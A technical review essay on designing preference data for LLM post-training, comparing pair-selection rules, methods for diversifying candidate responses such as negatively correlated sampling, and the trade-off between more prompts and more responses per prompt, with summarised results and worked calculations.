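Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, target the language model that DPO produces. They measure its quality by expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, which is the objective behind DPO. For n labelled pairs drawn according to a design D, they prove that the shortfall from the best possible model is at most a constant times

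$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\big)$$

The matrix I measures how strongly the model's behaviour depends on each direction in its parameters, and $\Sigma_D$ measures how thoroughly the selected pairs cover those directions. (The full statement uses a generalised inverse, because some directions cannot be identified from any comparison.) A lower bound of the same form also provably holds for any method of training on the labels.

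Suppose answers differ only in advice and tone, and each comparison varies just one of them. Let the entries of I be 9 for advice and 1 for tone. If a share w of the comparisons is about advice, the criterion is 9/w + 1/(1 − w). Its minimum is 16, at w = 3/4. An even split gives 20, so it would need 25% more labels for the same guarantee.

For a model whose scores are linear in the features, $\Sigma_D$ depends only on the feature differences between the paired responses, not on their margins. Han and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded, which keeps p away from 0 and 1, and absorb the factor p(1 − p) into the constants. Their bounds therefore match only up to constants, and those constants contain the entire effect of preferring close or distant pairs. The remaining criterion is closer to AEPO's diversity term, except that it covers all prompts together and gives more weight to the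 directions that affect behaviour.

The ideal design depends on the model that training is meant to produce, so the method uses the SFT model instead. The loss from this substitution is provably limited if training doesn't move the model far. The substitution also lets a developer select every pair before labelling starts.

Han and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data, where the substitute did almost as well as the ideal design and better than uniformly random pairs. Drawing both responses according to the SFT model's own probabilities did worst. This is roughly how a random pair of generated responses is drawn in practice, but a few responses held most of the probability in these tests, so the two responses were more likely to be identical than two long answers from a real model.

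In an experiment with GPT-2-large and film reviews, designed selection of one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts gave more reward at a given distance from the SFT model than arbitrary selection. A second experiment, with Pythia 2.8B, selected 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 existing comparisons in Anthropic's data, and designed selection again did better than arbitrary selection, as judged by GPT-4.1. The second experiment tested which prompts to label, since each already had its two responses, and it labelled at least half of the data, which is not a small number of annotations. Neither language-model experiment compared designed selection with small-margin selection.

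### The case for random pairs

Random selection is simple, and it is the only rule that doesn't rely on predictions, which are least reliable at the start, when labels are few. A biased predictor can also keep a rule from selecting the pairs that would reveal the predictor's mistakes, whereas random selection eventually includes them. Sampled responses already differ in many ways, so random pairs cover most of the directions in which training could move the model, and the example of advice and tone suggests that a perfect allocation may save only a modest number of labels. The alternatives have also had mixed results. The duelling-bandit rules that Melikidze and colleagues tried with DPO did worse than random pairs, while AEPO beat random pairs by about three points on AlpacaFarm.

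*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues) directly compares active and random selection. It uses online DPO, in which the model writes new candidates and a judge labels pairs throughout training. The active rule first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those where the model assigns its own responses the lowest probability on average. From these, it selects the pairs with the largest implicit margins for labelling.

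The experiments covered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, trained on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with judges ranging from a small DeBERTa reward model to GPT-5 mini. They also included Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on general instructions with three judges from the GPT-5 family. Random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, task and judge, and active selection did in the other 10. In all six combinations with a judge from the GPT-5 family, random pairs gave the higher rate, by 3 to 19 points. When GPT-5 itself judged Qwen 2.5 7B, random pairs reached 54.7% and active selection reached 49.0%, no improvement on the SFT model.

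Active selection led by more than three points in five combinations. In all five, the models trained on random pairs had lost an average of 9 to 12 points of accuracy on standard benchmarks over three runs. The standard deviations are so large that, in each combination, one of the three runs probably collapsed while the other two were fine. In one example of collapse with Gemma 2B, the responses shrank from about 200 characters to nothing, while the win rate according to the Beaver reward model rose above 70%.

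The best argument for active selection here is that it can prevent such collapses. On harmlessness, Gemma 2B with random pairs lost 9.6 points of accuracy under the Beaver judge and 12.4 under DeBERTa. With active selection, it lost at most 0.4. But active selection didn't prevent large losses on general instructions, where three combinations under each rule had an average loss of more than nine points. A better judge looks like a safer remedy, since accuracy held up in every combination with a GPT-5 judge.

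Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of selecting, labelling and training, about 20 times the 9 seconds for random pairs. The extra time matters a great deal if a reward model supplies the labels, but much less if people do. If a cycle labels 64 pairs, the labels would cost about $83 by Banerjee and colleagues' estimate, far more than three minutes on one graphics processor. With human annotators, the lack of any consistent gain is a stronger objection to active selection than the computing time.

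Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method, no method that selects for diversity, and no model above seven billion parameters. Their prompts also included no dedicated tests of programming or long reasoning, where a random pair may be more likely to contain two wrong answers.

### What "margin" means

Their active method is also an odd representative of uncertainty. The entropy step looks for prompts on which the model is unsure, but the margin step then picks the pairs that it separates most confidently. Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from using one word for three quantities:

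| Meaning of "margin" | What it takes to compute | How researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit margin | The model in training and its SFT copy | Yang and colleagues label the smallest, Oh and colleagues the largest |
| Predicted margin | A reward model | Zhao and Jun label margins that are small relative to their uncertainty, Melikidze and colleagues large ones |
| Quality gap | A judgement of both responses | Xiao and colleagues train on wide gaps, but not the widest |

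The implicit margin measures what training has changed, which may have little to do with quality. It is zero for every pair before training, so Oh and colleagues' rule cannot rank the pairs at first. Yang and colleagues avoided this by starting with a round of DPO.

Both studies trace large-margin selection to a method that Muldrew and colleagues proposed in 2024, but *CoAct* (2026) describes that method as labelling the pairs with the smallest reward differences. In DPO, a label that contradicts a confident model produces almost twice as large an update as a label on a pair the model rates equally. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could make large implicit margins useful when the model is untrained and the dataset tiny. However, a label that agrees with a confident model produces almost no update.

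Large margins are also often used to filter data that already have labels. *Less is More* (2025) combines implicit margins with reward-model margins, keeps the 10% of UltraFeedback with the largest margins, and reports gains of 3% to 8% on AlpacaEval 2. This saves training time and removes doubtful labels, but it doesn't reduce the cost of annotation because every pair has already been labelled.

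### Which findings really conflict

Yang and colleagues found that pairs with the largest implicit margins do worse than random pairs. Oh and colleagues mostly agree, finding that a rule that selects such pairs usually does no better than random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* did not test labelling pairs with small margins, so it isn't evidence against doing so.

Small implicit margins also don't contradict the evidence for wide quality gaps. The implicit margin predicted PairRM's choice only slightly better than chance, so a pair with a small one can easily contain a good answer and a bad one. But when an accurate reward model predicts a small margin, the responses probably are about equally good. This may be why InfoMax, which picks the least certain comparisons, selected pairs with narrow quality gaps and did poorly with DPO in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments. It did slightly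 better than random pairs for training reward models, which fits Zhao and Jun's results.

Melikidze and colleagues more than doubled the gain from random pairs by selecting pairs with wide predicted gaps, so selection can be worth the effort. But selection had much more room to help in their experiment, because their candidate responses came from 30 models of very different quality, while Oh and colleagues' came from one.

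It is harder to tell whether DPO benefits from close pairs. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that it might, but *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that difficult pairs can destabilise training with preference losses such as DPO's, even though they contain a useful signal. Yang and colleagues don't report how far apart their small-margin pairs were in quality. If the gaps were often wide, the best pairs to label may be those that an annotator can easily separate but the model has not learned to. Testing this would require varying the implicit margin and the quality gap independently.

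## Generating more varied candidate responses

All the rules so far choose among existing responses. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue that the candidates themselves need to be more varied. In their example, someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" to a chatbot. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular answer about healing taking time. If every candidate is secular, annotators will never see a religious one under any selection rule, so we can't learn from their labels who would have preferred it.

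Generating more candidates helps to some extent. If each response is religious with probability q, independently of the others, then N candidates include at least one religious response with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. For q = 1%, this probability is 4% with four candidates and 72% with 128. But the selection rule must then pick out the one religious response among 128 without any information that religion matters.

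### Wording, quality and values

Two responses can differ in wording, quality or values. If two secular answers give the same advice in different words, a label reflects at most a preference for one style. If one answer is thoughtful and the other breaks off halfway, almost every annotator will prefer the first. If a religious and a secular answer are equally well written, annotators will disagree about which is better, and none of them will be mistaken.

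The embedding distance that AEPO uses combines all of this into one number. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 when a language model sorted the responses by idea and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity only modestly predicts whether two responses share an idea.

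They did not test values, which are probably even harder to detect because one sentence about prayer can change a response's values and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose 70% of an embedding's squared length reflects the prompt, 25% the wording and 5% the values. Two responses with the same values and unrelated wording are at distance 0.25, while two with the same wording and unrelated values are at distance 0.05. A rule that rewards distance would pick the first pair, although only the second would reveal what the annotator values.

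### Ways to widen the pool

The simplest way to get more varied responses is to raise the temperature. Suppose the model gives "faith" a probability of 1% as the next word and "time" 99%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the probability of "faith" to 4.5%. But the temperature applies to every token. Where a wrong word has a probability of 0.1%, the same change raises it to 1%, and over 200 such tokens the chance of at least one wrong word goes from 18% to 86%. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 would exclude both these wrong words and "faith".

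Older experiments are consistent with this. *LLM Discussion* (2024) reports that higher temperatures made the wording more varied without making the answers more creative, and that the output became nonsense at temperatures of 1.6 and above. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) reports a weak link between temperature and novelty in stories, and some loss of coherence as temperature rises.

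Another option is to collect responses from several models, as Melikidze and colleagues did with their pool of 30. This reliably produces differences in quality if the models differ in size, but it is less clear that it produces different ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the responses formed two clusters, one around a river and the other around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and found no second cluster, but a river still appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, followed by a long tail of rarer images. They don't dispute that the responses are concentrated. They also point out that nobody had collected human metaphors for comparison, and people have likened time to a river since Heraclitus. Whatever people would have written, this is a lot of repetition for a developer who wants varied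 candidates.

A developer can also change the instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for avoiding clichés. All five spread the embeddings out in most comparisons. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0 at best, which could be chance, so the wider spread may again reflect wording more than content. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a more targeted method, which samples a short plan at temperature 1.2 and then has the model write the response at its normal temperature. The extra randomness affects what the response is about but not its grammar.

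Finally, the model can write several responses in a single output, so that it sees the earlier ones and can avoid repeating them. A popular version, Verbalized Sampling, also asks the model to state how probable each response is, but this may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a test on simple questions with many possible answers. GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers within 100 attempts when the prompt just asked for all of them, and 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

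### What developers report doing

Published pipelines mostly use several models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators compared two responses to each prompt, each from a different model. The models could differ in training data and alignment recipe, so one might be stronger at programming, for example. Meta says it used different models partly to make the data more diverse, and describes the process as similar to Llama 2's.

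Annotators on Llama 3 could also edit the chosen response or have the model revise it, and the edited version ranked above both originals. Editing can add an answer that no model generated, though it takes more of the annotator's time. For training, Meta kept only the pairs in which the annotator rated one response "better" or "significantly better", so it discarded close pairs after paying to have them labeled.

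More recent datasets use more models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used responses from 17 models, paired responses from different models, and had three to five people judge each pair. It then kept the three judgements that agreed most. This removes careless labels, but also some of the disagreement when annotators' values differ. *TaP* (2025) collected responses from 65 models, grouped them into five clusters by embedding, and took one from each cluster, which reduced the possible pairs per prompt from 2,080 to 10. Its selection rule is close to k-medoids.

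*PLURAL* (2026) instead starts with people's answers to an international values survey. A language model uses a participant's answers to write a prompt, a response that fits those answers, and a contrasting response. The two responses differ in values by design, but no participant sees them, so the preference is inferred from the survey.

### What people chose and what models wrote

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, first measured how much people's preferences vary. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast. Most of the prompts addressed one of two dimensions of values, which Inglehart and Welzel had derived from the World Values Survey:

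- Traditional values emphasise religion, family and authority, while secular-rational values emphasise reason and individual choice.
- Survival values emphasise economic and physical security, while self-expression values emphasise autonomy, tolerance and participation in decisions.

For each prompt, the researchers selected one response for each end of a dimension and one balanced response. They added a default response, which Llama 3.3 70B wrote without any mention of values. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose one of the four responses to each.

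A choice counted as 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced, and 0 if traditional or survival-oriented. A person's score on each dimension was the average of their choices. Scores varied widely within every country, and the overall pattern was similar across countries.

Then 21 language models answered the same prompts 20 times each at temperature 1. GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaned further towards one end of the dimension than the balanced response did. In English, almost all the models leaned on average towards secular-rational and self-expression values. The same was true to a lesser degree in French, Italian and Portuguese, while in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

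The English results matched 41% of people's scores. Zhang and colleagues counted a match when a person scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each dimension. The other 59% would not necessarily dislike what the models write. The analysis excludes every choice of the default response. Americans picked it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. With those choices included, people's scores also lean towards self-expression but stay balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

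Leaving out the default response also makes individual people's scores noisy. About 14 of a person's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, or roughly seven each if split evenly. An American who picked the default 61% of the time would have about three choices left per dimension. If they chose among the other three responses at random, their score would have a standard deviation of 0.24. The models' scores vary much less because they average over all the prompts. Some of the spread among people is therefore chance, but this doesn't explain why nearly all the models lean the same way.

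Annotators seldom see more than four responses at once, so the results for sets of four matter most for preference data. Zhang and colleagues report that 60% to 80% of these sets contained no traditional response, or no survival-oriented one. Their averages across models suggest the problem was slightly worse, with 85% of sets lacking a traditional response and 70% lacking a survival-oriented one. They also tried lower temperatures and found no consistent relationship between temperature and the values the responses covered.

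If traditional responses were equally likely for every prompt, 15% coverage in sets of four would mean that about 4% of responses were traditional, and 128 candidates would contain about five of them. But coverage could also be 15% because the models never write a traditional response for most prompts, and generating more candidates wouldn't help with those prompts.

### Negatively correlated sampling

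Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in a set makes another of that kind less likely. They implement it by prompting the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," without naming any particular values. The rest of the prompt only specifies how to separate the responses.

One test prompt was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" When GPT-4o answered it four times independently, every answer began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one said procrastination could be a sign that the user needed a break, another suggested spending five minutes on the task, and a third said that life isn't all about productivity. On average across models, writing answers together raised the share of sets containing a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share containing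 a survival-oriented response from 30% to 53%.

Negative correlation cannot by itself account for increases this large. If a share q of the responses to a prompt is traditional, four independent draws include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁴. The best one can do without changing q is to spread the traditional responses out so that no set has two of them unless it must. Coverage is then 4q, or 100% if q is above a quarter. The ratio of the two is largest at q = 1/4:

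$$\frac{\min(1, 4q)}{1-(1-q)^4} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-(3/4)^4} \approx 1.46$$

Spreading the responses out could therefore have raised coverage at most from 15% to 22% for traditional values and from 30% to 44% for survival values. The rest of the increase must come from the instruction making such responses more common. This makes the method more useful, because it can bring out answers the model would almost never give by default. It also means the candidates are no longer a sample of the model's ordinary behaviour.

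### What models learned from the varied responses

To test whether the variety helps training, Zhang and colleagues used the prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset about values, with 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. They compared three sets of candidates, with four responses per prompt:

- independent responses from Llama 3.3 70B at temperature 1;
- the original PRISM responses, which came from 21 models;
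- responses that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together under the new instruction.

GPT-4o labelled each set four times, once in favour of each of the four values. Zhang and colleagues then used the labels to align two Llama models with four methods: prompt-steering, which puts ten examples of preferred responses in the prompt; supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses; DPO; and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. GPT-4o judged how often the aligned model expressed the target value better than the original model did.

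The table gives the win rates of the 8-billion-parameter model in percent. The first number in each cell is for responses from 21 models, and the second is for negatively correlated responses from one model.

| Target value | Prompt-steering | Fine-tuning | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 50.2 → 53.8 | 49.9 → 57.0 | 52.7 → 70.1 | 49.9 → 64.4 |
| Traditional | 51.1 → 52.5 | 56.3 → 69.6 | 56.3 → 81.2 | 58.3 → 82.7 |
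| Self-expression | 54.5 → 77.0 | 52.3 → 77.1 | 63.2 → 95.8 | 53.8 → 87.7 |
| Survival | 49.4 → 42.8 | 61.4 → 73.9 | 61.6 → 80.8 | 65.0 → 79.6 |

The single model did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons, all except prompt-steering towards survival values. For the 70-billion-parameter model with DPO, win rates were 52% to 62% with responses from 21 models and 64% to 87% with negatively correlated responses.

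The comparison with independent responses from the same Llama model is cleaner, because the 21 PRISM models were different systems and wrote under a 256-token limit. With those independent responses, DPO gave the smaller model win rates of 52.8%, 48.9%, 67.6% and 50.9%, in the order of the table. A likely reason for these results is that GPT-4o called a tie when two responses expressed a value equally, and the procedure broke ties at random. If all four candidates express the same values, the labels are close to random. This would also explain why varied candidates helped with secular-rational values, which the models already favoured, because labels can only train the model to prefer those values if the set includes a less secular response.

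The GRPO results are harder to interpret. Some models collapsed into refusals, so Zhang and colleagues adjusted the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This penalty was often stronger for the independent responses than for the varied ones, and a stronger penalty leaves a model less room to learn a value. With DPO, the corresponding setting was the same for all three sets of candidates.

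### How far the evidence goes

Two dimensions of values are enough to show that ordinary sampling produces too little variety, because if it fails to produce contrasts on such broad dimensions, it probably misses finer ones too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for negatively correlated sampling is weaker, since they showed only that it helps with these two dimensions. Candidates that vary in values may still vary little in other respects. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded how far responses from Zhang and colleagues' later dataset agree with the user, and in 68% of the English pairs, both responses were equally agreeable.

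GPT-4o agreed with the labels on 80% to 91% of the short survey responses. On 120 comparisons of PRISM responses, its accuracy was 86% for traditional against secular-rational values and 78% for survival against self-expression. But when the models were compared with people, GPT-4o judged the models' open-ended answers, which could be much longer than the two- or three-sentence survey responses. One of the published judge prompts also mislabels the opposite of self-expression as "traditional" instead of "survival". In the training experiments, GPT-4o supplied both the labels and the final scores. That is fair for comparing candidate sets, but it doesn't show that people would notice or welcome the change.

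A more serious concern is that responses written to represent diverse values may not resemble anything the model would otherwise say. Some state a value explicitly instead of reflecting it in the substance of the answer. One of Llama's jointly written answers about procrastination began "As someone who values productivity". After prompt-steering towards secular-rational values, the smaller model answered a question about organic food "from a critical and nuanced perspective" and called itself a critical thinker. A judge looking for secular-rational values may reward such phrases, though a person may find them irritating. Zhang and colleagues evidently saw the problem, because they instructed the model to avoid such openings in the later dataset.

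Another reason for caution is that Llama also wrote the survey's value-laden responses under instructions to reflect different perspectives, and Americans still preferred the default most of the time. However, fine-tuning changed the models' answers to the test prompts, even though those prompts came with no instruction about diverse values. So training can carry the variety from prompting over into a model's answers without such prompting, at least as judged by GPT-4o. Responses that are unusual for the model may make DPO less effective, which is part of the wider question of off-policy data.

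### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used the method to collect labels from people. Their dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. In each comparison, an annotator chose one response out of four, so the annotation budget was about 933,000 responses. In the first turn of each conversation, Llama 3.3 70B wrote three of the responses together, and the fourth was its default response. In later turns, it wrote all four together.

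Annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, and explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. The median annotator completed 26 conversations. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The sample is not fully representative. For example, 69% of the annotators in India were men, and all annotators had to know some English. Zhang and colleagues therefore also provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not education.

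The dataset records who made each choice, which matters as much as the variety of the responses. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer the secular answer about loss and 40% always prefer the religious one. If a developer pools the labels, the Bradley-Terry model fits a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. It would fit the same difference if every annotator slightly preferred the secular answer and chose it 60% of the time. In both cases, DPO moves the model towards the secular answer for everyone, which in the first case includes the 40% who always prefer the religious one.

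## More responses per prompt or more prompts

Any developer with a fixed annotation budget has to choose between more prompts and more responses per prompt. More prompts cover more of what users may ask, while more responses to the same prompt give a better chance of finding a good answer and a bad one to compare. The annotators for Community Alignment read four responses for every choice. If they had read two, the same budget would have paid for twice as many choices.

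### A comparison at equal cost

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared using more responses per prompt with using more prompts in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*. They noted that Meta used two responses per prompt for Llama 2 to cover as many prompts as possible, while other projects ranked longer lists. They took prompts from hh-rlhf, which come with two responses each, and added a third and a fourth from the language models Curie and Alpaca. They then built datasets that needed the same number of judgements: 24,000 prompts with two responses, 16,000 with three, or 12,000 with four. They also built smaller versions with an eighth as many prompts.

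They trained two models, OPT with 1.3 billion parameters and LLaMA with seven billion. One training method was supervised fine-tuning on the best response to each prompt, and the other, Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), uses the whole ranking. The table gives the trained models' average scores from a reward model, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model and method | 24,000 × 2 | 16,000 × 3 | 12,000 × 4 | 3,000 × 2 | 2,000 × 3 | 1,500 × 4 |
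|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, PRO | 53.8 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 52.3 |
| OPT, fine-tuning | 52.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 | 50.5 | 51.3 | 51.9 |
| LLaMA, PRO | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.5 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuning | 54.6 | 55.5 | 56.1 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Four responses per prompt beat two in every row and at both sizes, despite using half as many prompts. GPT-4 also preferred LLaMA's answers when LLaMA was trained on longer rankings. Compared with 12,000 prompts with two responses each, doubling the prompts added 1.0 point for OPT with PRO, while doubling the responses per prompt added 2.5.

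Song and colleagues suggest that a few prompts are enough to bring out abilities the model already has, while more responses make it clearer what people prefer. But the extra responses came from different models, so longer rankings also included more models. Four responses from one model would probably have differed less from one another. The rankings came from an OpenAssistant reward model rather than from people, and a larger reward model from the same project gave the test scores.

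Fine-tuning also improved, although it uses only one response per prompt. That gain must come from the best of four responses being better than the best of two. PRO's loss includes the same fine-tuning term, so part of its gain probably has the same cause. DPO, which learns only from the difference between two responses, might gain less from the extra responses.

### Measuring the variety of prompts

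Extra prompts may have helped less because many of them resembled earlier ones. Song and colleagues therefore propose a measure of prompt diversity:

$$d = r_{\text{unique}} \cdot m^{p}$$

Here m is the number of prompts, and $r_{\text{unique}}$ is the number of distinct two-token sequences in them divided by the total number. With the exponent p set to 0.5, each additional prompt counts for less than the one before. For 12,000 prompts, d was 18.86, which implies that about 17% of the sequences were distinct.

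The trained models' scores rose roughly linearly with d. For OPT with PRO, a line fitted to d had about a quarter of the squared error of one fitted to the number of prompts. This is weaker evidence for d than it seems, because scores level off as prompts are added, so almost any measure that also levels off would fit better than the number of prompts. For new datasets, Song and colleagues even suggest searching for the exponent that gives the best straight line.

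They also used word overlap to choose prompts. Starting from 6,000 prompts, they added either 6,000 random ones or 6,000 that shared few two-token sequences with existing prompts. The low-overlap prompts raised d to 19.75 and improved the score in five of six comparisons, by less than a point each time. The measure is also a poor guide to content. "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" and "What removes merlot stains from clothes?" ask the same thing but have almost no sequences in common.

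### Why the benefit peaks

Song and colleagues stopped at four responses per prompt. In West-of-N runs on a fixed budget, Jinnai and Honda also found that four did better than two, but scores fell from eight onwards. Such a peak is to be expected, because each extra response widens the quality gap by less than the last but still uses budget that could go to more prompts.

With normally distributed quality and 2,000 error-free judgements, as in the earlier calculation, going from two responses to four widens the expected gap by 82%, but going from four to eight widens it by only 38%. Each step halves the number of prompts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the lost prompts would have added. The last two columns of the table assume that the benefit of training is proportional to the gap, multiplied either by the number of prompts or by its square root:

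| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Expected gap | Gap × prompts | Gap × √prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.13 | **1,128** | 35.7 |
| 4 | 500 | 2.06 | 1,029 | **46.0** |
| 8 | 250 | 2.85 | 712 | 45.0 |
| 16 | 125 | 3.53 | 442 | 39.5 |
| 128 | 15 | 5.19 | 78 | 20.1 |

If every prompt adds as much as the last, two responses per prompt are better than four. If the benefit instead grows as the square root of the number of prompts, four are best, eight are nearly as good and 128 are worse than two. Jinnai and Honda's win rates on AlpacaFarm had the same order, although those for two, four and eight responses were very close. More generally, if the benefit grows as the number of prompts to the power a, four responses are better than both two and eight when a is between about 0.47 and 0.87.

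The real peak could be above or below four responses per prompt. In Song and colleagues' data, doubling the prompts from 1,500 to 3,000 added 2.5 points for OPT with PRO, but doubling them from 12,000 to 24,000 added only 1.0. Returns from adding prompts therefore fell faster than the square root implies, which favours more responses per prompt. But Geng and colleagues found that the benefit of a wider gap also levels off, which favours fewer.

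Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, seem to contradict Song and colleagues. They trained reward models to recognise correct solutions to mathematics problems. Some datasets had 11,000 problems with 5 to 40 solutions each, and others had fewer problems with 40 solutions each. Among datasets with the same total number of solutions, such as 11,000 problems with 5 solutions each and 1,375 problems with 40 each, those with more problems consistently produced reward models better at picking a correct solution out of 4 or 64.

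But Song and colleagues compared two responses with four, and Hou and colleagues compared five with 40, so both results are compatible with a peak around four or five responses. The labels also differed. A solution is right or wrong by itself, so its label is useful even without a second response for comparison.

### What a ranking contains

A ranking of k responses contains k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, or six for four responses, and West-of-N keeps only one of them. Suppose an annotator ranks the answers about the wine stain in the order A, B, C, D. West-of-N trains the model to prefer salt and cold water (A) to throwing the shirt away (D), though the model may well do so already. It discards the comparison between A and vinegar (C), which could be more useful.

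The six comparisons from ranking four responses are worth less than six separate labels because they are not independent. If A is better than B, B better than C and C better than D, the other three results follow. Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways, so a ranking contains at most as much information as $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ independent choices between two responses. An annotator who overlooks a mistake in A may also get three comparisons wrong at once. Still, 4.6 is more than the two choices from splitting the same four responses into two pairs. If the cost depends only on how many responses people read, full rankings make good use of the budget, though people may find long rankings disproportionately hard.

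OpenAI collected such rankings for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt to speed up the collection of comparisons. When OpenAI shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. With nine responses, each one appears in eight comparisons, so even one pass repeats the same text many times. OpenAI solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together and averaging their losses:

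$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\frac{1}{k(k-1)/2} \sum_{y_i \succ y_j} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big)$$

The sum covers every pair in which the annotator ranked $y_i$ above $y_j$. Without the division, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four, since it has 36 comparisons instead of six. Processing a prompt's comparisons together also saves computation, because the reward model needs to score each response only once. Lambert describes this as typical practice.

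Asking annotators only for the best response takes less work. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they picked one of four, which gives three comparisons, each between the winner and another response. Unlike the choices in the calculation above, such choices can be noisy. The researchers agreed with each other on only about 60% of them, compared with 25% by chance.

### Training on several responses at once

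Instead of splitting a ranking into pairs, one can train on it as a series of choices. A is the best of four, B is the best of the remaining three, and C is better than D. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings, multiplies the probabilities of these choices. With s for the score of each response,

$$P(A \succ B \succ C \succ D) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}} \cdot \frac{e^{s_B}}{e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}} \cdot \frac{e^{s_C}}{e^{s_C}+e^{s_D}}$$

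If all four scores are equal, each of the 24 possible orders has probability 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24. PRO has the same structure and uses the language model's log-probabilities as scores. It also scales them by the differences between the responses' rewards, so that clear differences count for more. This scaling requires a numerical rating of each response, which a human ranking doesn't provide.

AMPO, the method of Gupta and colleagues, uses only a choice like the first of these, training on one good response against several bad ones. Gupta and colleagues generated 32 responses per prompt with Llama 3 8B Instruct and compared several ways to choose the bad ones. Training on only the best and worst responses gave a length-corrected win rate of 47.6% on AlpacaEval 2. Using several of the lowest-rated responses raised it to 50.8%, and taking the lowest-rated response from each cluster raised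 it to 52.4%. Choosing the bad responses so that every other poor response is similar to at least one of them gave 51.6%.

These gains may not come entirely from the extra responses, because the best-and-worst run used a different loss function, SimPO. AMPO doesn't save any labels, but once annotators have read several responses to a prompt, training on more than two of them doesn't require additional labels.

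### Pairs are not the same as judgements

More recent work varies both the number of labelled pairs and the number of candidates, N, from which each pair is drawn. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies reward models trained on pairs in which the chosen response is the best of N and the rejected one is either the worst or a random one of the others. It shows that a larger N widens the margins between responses, which makes their order easier to learn, but narrows the range of responses compared.

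Both responses in a pair can be worse than the median only if all N candidates are, which happens with probability $1/2^N$. That is 25% for N = 2, 6% for N = 4 and one in 65,536 for N = 16. With a large N, the reward model is therefore trained on almost no comparisons between two below-median responses. In a synthetic experiment, a larger N did better when there were few pairs, but N = 2 matched or beat it from 8,192 pairs onwards.

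Pukdee and colleagues also ran an experiment with prompts from UltraFeedback, responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a reward model as the annotator. In this experiment, N = 2 caught up with larger N but didn't overtake it. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. They conclude that developers should choose a larger N when labels are scarce.

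That advice counts each pair as one label, however many responses someone had to read to find it. If each response counts as one judgement, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 require 32,768 judgements, while 8,192 pairs with N = 2 require 16,384. The smaller N therefore achieves the same accuracy at half the annotation cost.

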